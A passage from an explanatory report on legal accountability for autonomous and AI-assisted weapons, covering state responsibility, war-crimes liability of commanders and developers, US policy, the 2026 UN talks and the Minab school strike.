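Here Z is a weight between 0 and 1 that grows as the customer accumulates experience. If Z is 0.3 and a company halves a previously average claims rate while the rest of the group stays the same, its estimated claims fall by only 15 per cent. After a dangerous update, the company's premium would also rise by too little at first. Insurers could respond faster if companies gave them mileage and claims for each software version, but data for one version in one city are often too sparse for insurers to set a price with confidence.

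Lawsuits can reveal problems sooner than premiums do, if the evidence becomes public. Electrek reports that Judge Bloom sanctioned Tesla for wilful violations after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the victims did not exist. Many cases end before the evidence becomes public. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* that Tesla settled a lawsuit in September 2026 over a fatal 2023 Autopilot crash into a parked fire truck. A settlement can compensate a family sooner, but other manufacturers and drivers may learn little from it unless the crash data become public another way.

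## Applying the law of armed conflict to states

Someone injured by a self-driving car can usually sue or claim from an insurer, but a civilian injured by a weapon in wartime seldom can, because the rules on attacks are mostly obligations between states. These rules, the law of armed conflict, come from treaties and from custom, meaning practices that states follow because they believe the law requires them to. More than 170 states have joined the main treaty on attacks, the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel, Iran, India and Turkey have not, but custom still binds them.

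### From buying a weapon to investigating its use

| Duty | What the state must do | Does it bind states outside the Protocol? |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons review (Article 36) | Determine, while developing or acquiring a new weapon, whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances | Disputed, though the United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy |
| Distinction | Direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives | Yes |
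| Proportionality | Refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage | Yes |
| Feasible precautions | Do everything feasible to check the target, choose methods that reduce civilian harm, and stop if the target proves to be civilian | Yes |
| Presumption in doubt | Treat people as civilians when their status is in doubt | Broadly, but states disagree about how much doubt is enough |
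| Investigation | Investigate suspected war crimes and suppress other violations | Yes |

Software makes some of these duties harder to apply. Suppose a program estimates a 70 per cent probability that a van is carrying rockets. If its probabilities are accurate, three in ten such vans are carrying no rockets. The Protocol sets no percentage at which doubt ends. Britain accepted the Protocol's rule on doubt only for substantial doubt that remains after a commander has assessed the information. Under the Pentagon's law of war manual, as revised in 2023, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military targets. Under either the British or the American version, an analyst who sees children around the van can't ignore them because the score is above some threshold.

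Proportionality is even harder to delegate to a machine. A program may be able to estimate how many people are in a building, but the value of destroying the building depends on the battle around it and can change within an hour. If a drone chooses its own targets for six hours, the commander has to judge proportionality for the whole period at launch. When nobody can recall a weapon, the commander's only way to meet the duty to stop an attack is to plan ahead, by keeping the weapon's flight short and its search area free of civilians.

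### What error rate could a review accept?

No treaty sets an acceptable margin of error. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia came closest to setting one in 2011, when its trial judges treated shells that had landed more than 200 metres from a military target in the Croatian town of Knin as evidence of unlawful attacks. The appeal judges rejected the 200-metre standard the following year because the trial judges had not explained where it came from.

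A reviewer could still use numbers to decide where a weapon may operate. Suppose the reviewer decides that no more than 1 per cent of the vehicles a weapon attacks should be civilian. With the classifier that mislabels one civilian vehicle in 1,000, the weapon would meet that limit only where it encounters at most about ten civilian vehicles for each military one. In a town with 99 civilian vehicles for each military one, the error rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000, and showing that it had would take about 30,000 error-free tests on civilian vehicles.

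The 1 per cent limit is contestable. A state may not attack any civilians, but every weapon sometimes hits the wrong thing, so a reviewer who demanded no errors would have to ban every weapon. The best comparison is probably with the other methods available for the same task. The duty of precaution already requires a state to choose the method that endangers civilians least, if the military advantage is similar. A weapon that makes more mistakes than the soldiers it replaces would be hard to justify on this basis, even if its error rate is low.

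Reviewers also need time and a rule about updates. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that a US memo of 28 September 2026 calls for lawyers to review counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the information they need. Ten days may be enough for a net launcher, but it is enough for a learned classifier only if someone has already done the testing. On updates, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty, objected to the word "significant" in a draft UN text that called for reviews of changes with a significant effect on targeting. The campaign has a point, since the update that led Waymo's cars to pass school buses changed only how they predicted traffic. But a full legal review of every minor correction would delay urgent ones, such as the Patriot's clock fix. A reasonable compromise would be to repeat the same tests after every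 update and send any change in the results to the lawyers.

### When a machine error breaks the law

If a fin snaps on a well-maintained missile and the missile hits a house, this is a *malfunction*. Nobody aimed at the house, and if nothing had suggested that the fin would fail, the state has probably not broken the law.

Suppose instead that a drone crew watches men carry long tubes into an isolated barn from which rockets were fired the night before. The crew looks for civilians, finds none and attacks. If the tubes turn out to be irrigation pipes, the crew has made a *reasonable mistake of fact*.

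In January 2020 an Iranian air-defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran's investigators reported that the crew had moved the unit without realigning its radar, so the airliner appeared to be coming from the wrong direction. Whatever the crew believed, the error was foreseeable, because anyone who designs or operates a mobile radar knows that it can be misaligned after a move. A state that doesn't guard against such an error has failed to take a feasible precaution.

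Lawyers disagree most about the irrigation pipes. On one view, the state did nothing unlawful, because the rules require attackers to act reasonably on the information they have. Several states formally stated this interpretation of the rules when they joined the Protocol. On the other view, the state attacked civilians, and its sincerity affects only how much blame it deserves. Supporters of this view can point to the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which list the circumstances that excuse a state. The list includes *force majeure*, an unforeseen or irresistible event that makes compliance impossible, but not mistake.

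The first view fits the wording of the rules on precautions better, since a duty to do what is feasible makes little sense if a state can do all that is feasible and still be in breach. The second has the advantage that the victims' government doesn't have to prove what the attackers were thinking.

A tribunal can sometimes hold a state liable for harming civilians without finding that the state intended to harm them. In June 1998 Eritrean aircraft dropped cluster bombs on a neighbourhood around a school in Mekele, Ethiopia, killing more than 50 civilians. Eritrea called it an accident. The commission that judged the two countries' claims was not convinced that Eritrea had meant to hit the neighbourhood, but in 2004 it held Eritrea liable for failing to take all feasible precautions.

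The disagreement changes when a weapon chooses its own target, because a mistake of fact is a false belief and no person held any belief about that target. The relevant belief is the commander's expectation that the weapon would attack only military objectives in that place and period. That expectation is reasonable only if tests in similar conditions support it, so a state that never ran those tests has a poor excuse even if its commander was honest. Whether the commander personally committed a crime is a separate question that depends on intent.

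### Iran Air Flight 655

The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz on 3 July 1988 when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The Aegis system tracked the airliner climbing to about 12,000 feet and picked up its civilian identification signal. But a sailor had reported a military signal associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. That signal may have come from an aircraft on the ground at the airport. The crew checked a timetable of civilian flights and failed to find Flight 655, which had left 27 minutes late. They believed a fighter was diving towards them, and the captain had less than four minutes to decide whether to fire.

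The airliner did not answer the ship's warnings. Most of them went out on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive, and the ship had no radio for listening to civilian air traffic control.

A Navy inquiry found that Aegis had worked as designed and did not recommend disciplining the captain, given what the crew had told him. Even if his mistake was reasonable, the United States might still have failed to take feasible precautions. It had sent the ship to operate beneath a busy airway, and a radio tuned to civilian controllers would have been a cheap safeguard. A review of only the captain's last four minutes would leave out these decisions, which others had months to make.

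No court ruled on the point. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice in 1989, relying on aviation treaties and a 1955 treaty of friendship, but the two governments settled in 1996. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians killed, with $300,000 for each wage-earning victim and $150,000 for each of the others. It expressed regret but did not admit legal liability.

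Families also sued the US government and the companies that had helped build Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against the government because US law bars claims arising from the military's combat activities in time of war. The court applied this rule even though Congress had not declared war and the victims were civilians. It dismissed the claims against the companies for similar reasons, without deciding whether the system's design was defective.

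### Attribution, reparation and Crootof's proposal

Under the 2001 Articles on State Responsibility, it is seldom difficult to attribute the use of an autonomous weapon to a state. A state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces even when soldiers exceed their orders, and it can't avoid responsibility by showing that a contractor wrote the faulty code. If it has breached an obligation, it must make full reparation by restoring what it can, paying compensation, and sometimes acknowledging the wrong.

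Proving a breach and finding somewhere to bring the claim are both difficult. The International Court of Justice hears only cases that both states have agreed to let it decide. National courts generally can't try a foreign state for what its forces do in war. Victims therefore depend on their own government to bring a claim, but that government may trade the claim for something else, or may itself be the one that attacked them.

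*War Torts* (2016), by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, argues that states should pay for serious harm caused by their autonomous weapons without proof of fault, because these weapons can cause such harm without anyone intending it. In 2022, she extended the proposal to civilian harm from any weapon, including harm from lawful attacks. Strict liability between states has a precedent in a 1972 treaty that makes a country liable for damage its space objects cause on the ground. The Soviet Union paid Canada C$3 million after a nuclear-powered satellite scattered debris there in 1978.

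The 2022 version is better. Suppose soldiers would kill ten civilians in an operation and autonomous weapons would kill four. The safer choice would cost a state more if it had to pay only for harm from autonomous weapons, but less if it had to pay for all civilian harm.

The payments might do little to change how armies behave. At the highest rate paid for Flight 655, four deaths would cost $1.2 million, less than a single modern Patriot interceptor. States may also object that an enemy could increase the payments by hiding among civilians or disguising civilian vehicles as military ones. The proposal is stronger as a way to compensate families, since they would no longer have to prove why the software failed. Its main weakness is that the states that would have to pay must agree to it.

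### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) sets US military policy on autonomous weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each target. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that the phrase has never had a clear definition.

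The directive requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three to approve it before the military fields it. They check, among other things, that the military has tested the weapon under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, that engineers can reprogram it quickly, and that lawyers have reviewed it. A substantial change to its algorithms, targets or surroundings can require a new approval. The directive's stated aim is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", but it gives no number.

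Some weapons are exempt from this senior review, including supervised systems that defend bases against sudden attacks by engaging objects and not people. The exemption seems to cover a Patriot battery set to fire automatically at missiles, although one in that mode killed a US Navy pilot in 2003. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised both the waivers and the directive's ambiguous terms. The directive covers only weapons, so it may leave out software that just recommends targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* favours treating the whole chain from detection to attack as a weapon system, which would include such software.

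According to CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, wants the update to tighten the definitions. The update was due by 3 September, but IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* reports that the Pentagon had not released a new version by late that month. The 2023 text remains the latest public version.

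Other policy is moving towards more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The Pentagon responded that a person is always involved in critical decisions.

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill in June that would put the directive's review process into law. The bill would also require weapons to record how they selected targets, and would create a register of failures and near misses, which could eventually provide the error rates that reviewers lack. Liang reports that the House version is less specific, and that the Pentagon has proposed cutting the budget of its operational testing office by two thirds. If that cut goes through, the law could require more testing when there are fewer people to do it.

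### What the UN talks produced in 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. On 4 September 2026 the convention's expert group adopted a report setting out elements of a possible agreement. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised the report at a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

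The report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. This is an achievement, since the Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in March that international talks had no agreed definition. The chair explained in a United Nations transcript that the description depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. It would include a drone that attacks any tank it finds, but not a missile that attacks a particular formation chosen by its operators.

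The table compares the report with earlier drafts. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) is the expert group's December draft. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the draft the group took into its final session.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Report of 4 September |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Human judgement and control, including limits on the type of target, duration, area and number of attacks | Control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law, exercised directly or indirectly |
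| Testing | Realistic testing, and weapons that are predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | Measures so that people can understand a weapon's use and likely effects, without those four requirements |
| Changes to the weapon | Legal review of changes that significantly affect targeting, and no significant change to the mission without a person | Both subjects left for further work, according to France |
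| Accountability | People remain responsible, and states investigate incidents that may have broken the law | Measures on responsibility and accountability, with practical details left for further work |

IANS, citing *The Washington Post*, reports that US and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day. They also removed provisions on ethical considerations and on human review of AI-identified targets before an attack. Losing traceability may matter most for accountability, because investigators who can't reconstruct why a weapon selected its target will struggle to tell a malfunction from a foreseeable error.

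The wording on control is weaker too. Human Rights Watch, in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), had urged states to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". The American and Turkish delegations referred to "control and human judgment", which leaves some room to argue that software can exercise the control. Turkey also stated for the record that "must" in the text only restates duties a state already has, and that accepting the text did not mean accepting those duties, including the duty to review weapons, as customary law.

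The review conference in November was supposed to decide what came next. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reported record support for negotiating binding rules. But ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that on 21 November the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, writes that Russia objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of "prohibitions and restrictions", and that both disappeared from the text in the last hours. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News also reports that the final text was softened.

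### Is existing law enough?

Russia told the meeting in September that existing law fully applies to weapons that use AI, that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that each state should decide how to exercise control. India warned against stigmatising the technology or impeding legitimate research. The United States wants more work on how existing rules apply. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States also voted against a UN resolution on military AI, saying the resolution risked leading to global governance.

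The best argument for this position is that the existing rules protect civilians whatever weapon a state uses. If autonomous weapons eventually make fewer mistakes than soldiers, as Arkin expects, a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. Compliance with a treaty would also be hard to verify, because a software update could remove the requirement that a drone wait for permission before attacking.

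Austria replied that without common rules, states will interpret the law in many different ways. Turkey's statement supports this by showing that states can agree on a sentence about weapons reviews and still disagree about whether it binds them.

The ICRC proposes two rules that go beyond existing law. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people, because it is hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not risk attacking civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The other would limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A tank's military nature does not change, but a civilian bus that is a lawful target while carrying soldiers may be taking children to school by the time a weapon reaches it.

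The second rule deals with a common source of error without requiring anyone to agree on an error rate. But it would prevent an army from sending an autonomous weapon against a pickup truck carrying a machine gun, which many armed groups use to fight. The first rule would do more to protect people, but armies facing large infantry attacks will be reluctant to accept it.

States that want binding rules could write a treaty outside the convention, as they did for landmines in 1997. South Africa and South Korea warned in September against splitting the discussion between forums. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and a new treaty without them would leave many of the most capable weapons outside its rules. It could still require its members to test and review the weapons they buy to a common standard, which manufacturers would have to meet to sell to them.

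## Applying criminal law to commanders, operators and developers

Unlike state responsibility, which can make a government pay, criminal law can put people in prison. A conviction usually depends on what the accused knew and intended as well as what they did. When a weapon chooses its own target, its commanders, operators and developers may have known very little about the attack that killed civilians.

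### Attacking civilians

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians who are not taking a direct part in the fighting. The prosecution must prove that the accused directed an attack, that such civilians were its target, and that the accused intended them to be. It must also prove that the attack was part of an armed conflict and that the accused knew there was one, but it does not have to prove that anyone died.

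Article 30 of the Statute requires intent and knowledge unless another rule provides otherwise. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events", which the ICC's judges have interpreted as virtual certainty. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact is a defence if it means the accused lacked the required state of mind. A soldier who attacks an ambulance because he honestly believes it is a tank has therefore not committed this crime. The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller adds that this holds even if the belief was grossly negligent (Heller (2023), *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*).

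Article 85 of Additional Protocol I defines a similar crime, which states must prosecute. It applies when someone attacks civilians "wilfully" and causes death or serious injury.

Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to destroy army trucks on a road, and it attacks a bus, killing the civilians aboard. Whether this is a war crime depends on the commander's state of mind:

| State of mind | Example | Crime under the Rome Statute? | Crime under Protocol I? |
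|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | The commander set the drone to attack buses in order to kill the passengers | Yes | Yes |
| Knowledge | The commander wanted to destroy only trucks, but knew that the drone attacks every large vehicle and that a bus was coming | Probably | Yes |
| Recklessness | The commander had read that the drone mistakes one bus in five for a truck, and sent it anyway | Probably not | Yes, on the usual reading |
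| Negligence | The commander never opened the test report | No | No |

The second row is marked "probably" because an early ICC ruling required direct intent, which might exclude a commander who did not want to hit the bus.

Recklessness can become knowledge as the number of encounters grows. If the commander knows that 20 buses will pass while the drone is on patrol, the chance that it will mistake at least one for a truck is nearly 99 per cent (1 − 0.8²⁰). A prosecutor could argue that this is virtual certainty. A court would probably not extend that argument to an official who approves 10,000 uses of a much more reliable weapon, even though the official can also be practically certain that some errors will occur. The same reasoning would make anyone who commanded artillery for long enough guilty of a war crime.

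Launching a disproportionate attack is a separate crime, but the attacker must know that the harm to civilians will be clearly excessive. The charge would therefore be hard to apply if a drone unexpectedly attacked a bus.

### The dispute over recklessness

The ICRC's commentary on Protocol I, quoted by Crimes of War, explains that "wilfully" covers recklessness, where someone is not certain of a result but accepts that it may happen. It does not cover ordinary negligence. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also accepted recklessness in 2003, when it convicted Stanislav Galić, the Bosnian Serb general whose forces shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo.

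The ICC has been stricter. In the case of the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga, it declined to base liability on foreseeing or accepting a risk, according to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025). *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, 2022) reports that opinion on this point is still divided. Lawyers also disagree about whether recklessness suffices under customary law, which applies to states outside both treaties. Heller accepts that it sometimes does, while *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes* (Cox, 2021) critically examines the claim that tribunals have established recklessness as sufficient for war crimes in general.

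The strict view works badly for autonomous weapons. A commander could read that a drone misidentifies one bus in five, send it down a road used by buses, and escape conviction because the error was not virtually certain. A fair recklessness standard would punish only unjustified risks, because every attack in a town puts civilians at some risk and the law permits many such attacks. A commander who had taken all feasible precautions would have a defence.

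Bo's *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021) concludes that most people working with AI in targeting would not meet even this standard, because the technology changes what they can understand. To be reckless, an analyst must be aware of the risk, and one who trusts the software completely may never consider that it could be wrong. Automation bias can therefore be a defence.

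### Operators who fail to stop an attack

People who supervise weapons may do wrong by failing to act, as when an operator sees the drone turn towards the bus and doesn't abort the attack. Protocol I requires states to punish grave breaches that result from a failure to act when there was a duty to do so. The Rome Statute has no such general rule, and Bo notes that its drafters deleted a proposed one. An operator who fails to check a target may break the duty to take precautions, but neither treaty makes this a crime in itself.

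The operator must also have been able to prevent the harm. If an abort order takes seven seconds to take effect and a bus comes into view three seconds before impact, convicting the operator would be unjust.

Another difficulty is that an attack by a weapon that distinguishes poorly between civilians and combatants may not be aimed at civilians. Tribunals have dealt with this by treating some indiscriminate attacks as attacks on civilians, as the ICC did in convicting another Congolese commander, Bosco Ntaganda. Bo points out that attacking civilians involves choosing them as the target, whereas an indiscriminate attack usually involves risking their lives.

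### Command responsibility

Commanders can be guilty of crimes that their soldiers committed without orders. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a court would have to find that:

1. The forces committed a crime.
2. The commander had effective control over them.
3. The commander knew, or should have known, that they were committing the crime or about to.
4. The commander failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or repress it, or to refer it for investigation and prosecution.
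5. The crime resulted from the commander's failure to control the forces properly.

Civilian superiors, such as a contractor's managers, can be liable only if they knew of the crime or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it. Showing that they should have known is not enough.

If an autonomous drone attacks a bus by mistake, the commander can't be held responsible for failing to prevent or punish a crime unless a person committed one, because a drone has no state of mind and can't commit a crime itself. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) identifies three further obstacles. The commander may not be able to predict what the weapon will do, can't punish it, and may lose control of it if communications fail or it acts too quickly.

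Oddly, a commander whose soldiers massacre the passengers can go to prison under a negligence standard, for what the commander should have known, but one who negligently sends a drone that kills the same passengers cannot. The rule for soldiers' crimes is stricter because soldiers can disobey and officers are supposed to control them. It makes more sense to judge the commander who sent the drone by the decision to use it, but a conviction would then require intent or knowledge.

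Command responsibility still applies when a person has used a machine to commit a crime. Heller cites a ruling by the Yugoslavia tribunal that prosecutors need not identify the culprit if they can show the culprit belonged to a group under the commander's control. If someone in a drone unit deliberately set a drone to attack buses, a court could convict the unit's commander without finding out who did it.

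Showing what a commander should have known may be harder. Scherer (2016), in *Who's to Blame (Part 5)*, imagines an autonomous weapon supporting a platoon in Sana'a, Yemen. It fires at a house that resembles sniper nests from an earlier war and kills ten civilians. The general, the major and the lieutenant who sent it had all used the same model without trouble. Scherer argues that they would have needed to know both how the model works and what this unit had learned on its earlier missions.

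Human Rights Watch asks whether one machine's mistake would put every commander of that model on notice. There is good reason to doubt this if the machines learn separately in the field. When a whole fleet runs the same software, however, one machine's mistake is evidence about all the others, and it should put their commanders on notice, provided the army tells them. It would also be much easier to describe a commander who ignored the warning as reckless.

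### Developers and contractors

Developers are usually further from the crime than commanders and operators. They may finish their work years before a war begins, without knowing who will use the weapon or where. A war crime must be connected to an armed conflict, and it is unclear when code written in peacetime would qualify. Other people also make decisions between the programming and the attack. In *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), Bo expects causation to depend on what the developer could foresee, which may be impossible to establish for some opaque AI systems.

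Heller suggests that some developers could be guilty of aiding and abetting. In one example, a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it did not know about the problem, but the programmer knew about it from testing. Heller thinks a court could convict the programmer.

It is doubtful that the programmer could be convicted as an accomplice, because an accomplice needs a crime to assist, and in this example the officer committed none. Prosecutors could argue instead that the programmer committed the crime through an innocent officer, which the Rome Statute allows. They would still have to prove intent, and knowing that software has a weakness is different from intending an attack on policemen. The Statute also requires an accomplice to act for the purpose of facilitating the crime, whereas a programmer who hides a bad test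 result to win a contract is acting for money. It would be much easier to convict a programmer who builds a target list for an army that is openly massacring civilians.

In 2015, Human Rights Watch described other barriers to civil suits against the US military and its contractors. Besides the combat immunity that blocked the Flight 655 families' claims, the government is generally immune from claims over policy choices, which would probably include its choice of weapons, and from claims arising in a foreign country. Contractors have a defence if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon met them, and the contractor did not hide dangers that the government didn't know about. Courts have also extended the combat immunity to manufacturers, including the maker of a missile that mistakenly targeted friendly forces near the Kuwaiti-Saudi border.

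The specification defence is reasonable when the military has chosen a design knowing its risks. It fits learned software less well, because officials can approve an error rate without knowing which errors the software will make. Since the defence depends on disclosing known dangers, it encourages contractors to share bad test results, but it also gives cynical contractors a reason not to run the tests.

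### Kunduz and Kabul

A US strike in Kunduz, Afghanistan, is an example of mistakes made by people rather than machines. On 3 October 2015, an AC-130 gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital for about half an hour, killing 42 people. The crew had been looking for a government building about 400 metres away that the Taliban had seized.

US Central Command's investigation found that the crew had taken off early, without a full briefing or the list of protected sites. A failed data link kept them from receiving the list in the air. The aircraft had moved away because the crew feared a missile, and from its new position the targeting system directed them to an empty field. They chose the nearest large building that seemed to fit their description. The system later pointed to the correct building, but they kept to their first choice. About a minute before firing, they gave the hospital's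 coordinates to their headquarters, which had access to the list, but nobody there noticed the match.

The investigation concluded that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. Central Command said this was not a war crime because nobody had intended to attack a hospital. The military disciplined 16 people, including a general, with measures such as reprimands and removal from command, but brought no criminal charges. It offered $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person wounded.

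On 29 August 2021, a US strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, the aid worker Zemari Ahmadi and nine members of his family. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport, and US forces were expecting another attack. They watched Ahmadi's car for about eight hours and apparently mistook water containers for explosives. The Air Force inspector general blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, and found that video had shown a child at the site two minutes before the strike. In December 2021, the defense secretary accepted senior commanders' recommendations on the case, and nobody was punished.

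In both cases, an honest mistake would probably be a good defence to a charge of attacking civilians. But US military law also has offences such as dereliction of duty and negligent homicide, which don't require intent to harm civilians. Such charges were legally possible, though they might have failed at trial. The same armed forces that carried out the strikes decided not to bring them. The ICC had jurisdiction over war crimes in Afghanistan, but in 2021 its prosecutor gave priority to alleged crimes by the Taliban and Islamic State over those by US forces.

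### Does automation add a gap or widen one?

Human Rights Watch argues that an autonomous weapon removes the soldier who pulled the trigger, the one person a court could have tried. Operators and commanders would rarely have the intent or knowledge needed for a conviction, programmers might not foresee the attack, and civil claims would usually fail. No-fault compensation would help victims, but it would not condemn or deter anyone. Human Rights Watch therefore wants a ban on these weapons. Sparrow reached the same conclusion on moral grounds.

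Heller replies that war already causes many deaths for which no court can punish anyone, such as when wind carries bombs into a civilian area or a drone operator mistakes mourners for fighters. The objection holds only if autonomous weapons would cause more of these deaths than soldiers do.

Suppose soldiers wrongly kill 100 civilians in a campaign, 20 deliberately and 80 through honest mistakes. Autonomous weapons doing the same job wrongly kill 50, all through errors that nobody intended or foresaw. The number of deaths for which no one could be punished falls from 80 to 50, so by Heller's test the gap has shrunk. But the share of deaths for which someone could be punished falls from 20 per cent to zero. Heller's measure is better for deciding whether to use the weapons, because they kill 50 fewer civilians. The share of punishable deaths shows that criminal law would do nothing to reduce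 the remaining 50, so pressure to reduce them would have to come from elsewhere.

Bo objects to the comparison because people and machines increasingly choose targets together, which makes their errors hard to count separately, and because present levels of impunity are a poor standard. Calling something a "mistake" can hide failures throughout an organisation, with each person blaming someone else's estimate or intelligence. As of 2025, Bo knew of no prosecution for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or AI targeting software. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, answers that whether AI makes soldiers' targeting better or worse is an empirical question. That is right, but armies don't publish the figures needed to settle it, just as they don't publish those needed to test Arkin's prediction.

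The Kunduz strike supports Bo's point about organisations. Even if software had picked the building, the missing briefing, the missing list and the oversight at headquarters would still have been human failures, and the military could still have disciplined people for them. In Kabul, the central error was that people misinterpreted the video. If software had made that error, investigators would have had fewer human judgements to examine, although the people who did make it went unpunished anyway.

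Automation therefore seems mostly to widen an existing gap in criminal responsibility. It creates a new problem when a machine does what would plainly be a crime if a soldier did it, such as shooting people who are surrendering, and no person intended or foresaw it. In such a case, the state could pay reparations to the families without proof that any individual was guilty. The army could also discipline an officer who fielded an untested weapon or ignored a warning, but that would be at its discretion.

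The policy brief *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* proposes asking whether a technology will expand or contract the degree to which anyone in the organisation answers for harm. A drone might leave more people answerable than the Kunduz gunship did if it kept complete logs and was used by a named officer who had accepted its known error rate in writing, but it would leave fewer if it kept no logs and nobody had told the officer about its errors.

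## Tracing responsibility for two strikes in 2026

In Minab, in southern Iran, US missiles hit a school after people approved a target that software had helped select. In Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, a Russian drone killed three civilians, and investigators say it picked its own target. Neither the US nor the Russian government has published an account of what went wrong, so much of the evidence comes from anonymous American officials and Ukrainian investigators.

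### How the Minab school became a target

US and Israeli forces began bombing Iran at 9.45 a.m. local time on 28 February 2026. An hour later, according to the provincial governor quoted by Amnesty International, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) calls it the deadliest reported strike of the war.

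The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. US Central Command planned the strike using the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines data from more than 150 sources to help staff choose targets and direct operations. The fullest account, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, relies mainly on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry.

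| Link | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The site | By about 2017, new walls and entrances separated the school from the compound | Commercial satellite images |
| The database | The site was still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility | Anonymous officials |
| The analyst's note | In 2019 an analyst recorded the changes in a system with no connection to the main intelligence database | Anonymous officials |
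| The target list | With Maven, staff did in minutes much of the work that used to take hours | Anonymous officials |
| The recommendation | The site emerged as a target for the first day | Anonymous officials |
| The civilian-harm check | No specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed the site | Anonymous officials |
| The approval | Someone authorised the strike | Unknown who, what they saw and how long they spent on it |
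| The strike | Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds | Anonymous officials and UN investigators attribute it to the US, which has not publicly accepted responsibility |

An early *New York Times* report, relayed by Middle East Eye, attributed the error to Central Command officers who had created the target coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The later account is compatible with this but adds that someone had noticed the change and that staff had relied too much on Maven.

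The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that a UN fact-finding mission found the US had relied on intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site. If so, planners had a second reason to attack, and correcting the database might not have removed the site from the list. But they would at least have known that the site where they expected to find the commander was a school.

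The missiles seem to have worked. The Associated Press article *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the school was the intended point of impact, so a more accurate missile would still have hit it.

### Too many targets for the people checking them

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the demand for such a large attack left less time to finalize the targets.

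Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. Its checks weren't mandatory, but they had become routine, and officials said the team was left out of the planning both by choice and because of the cuts.

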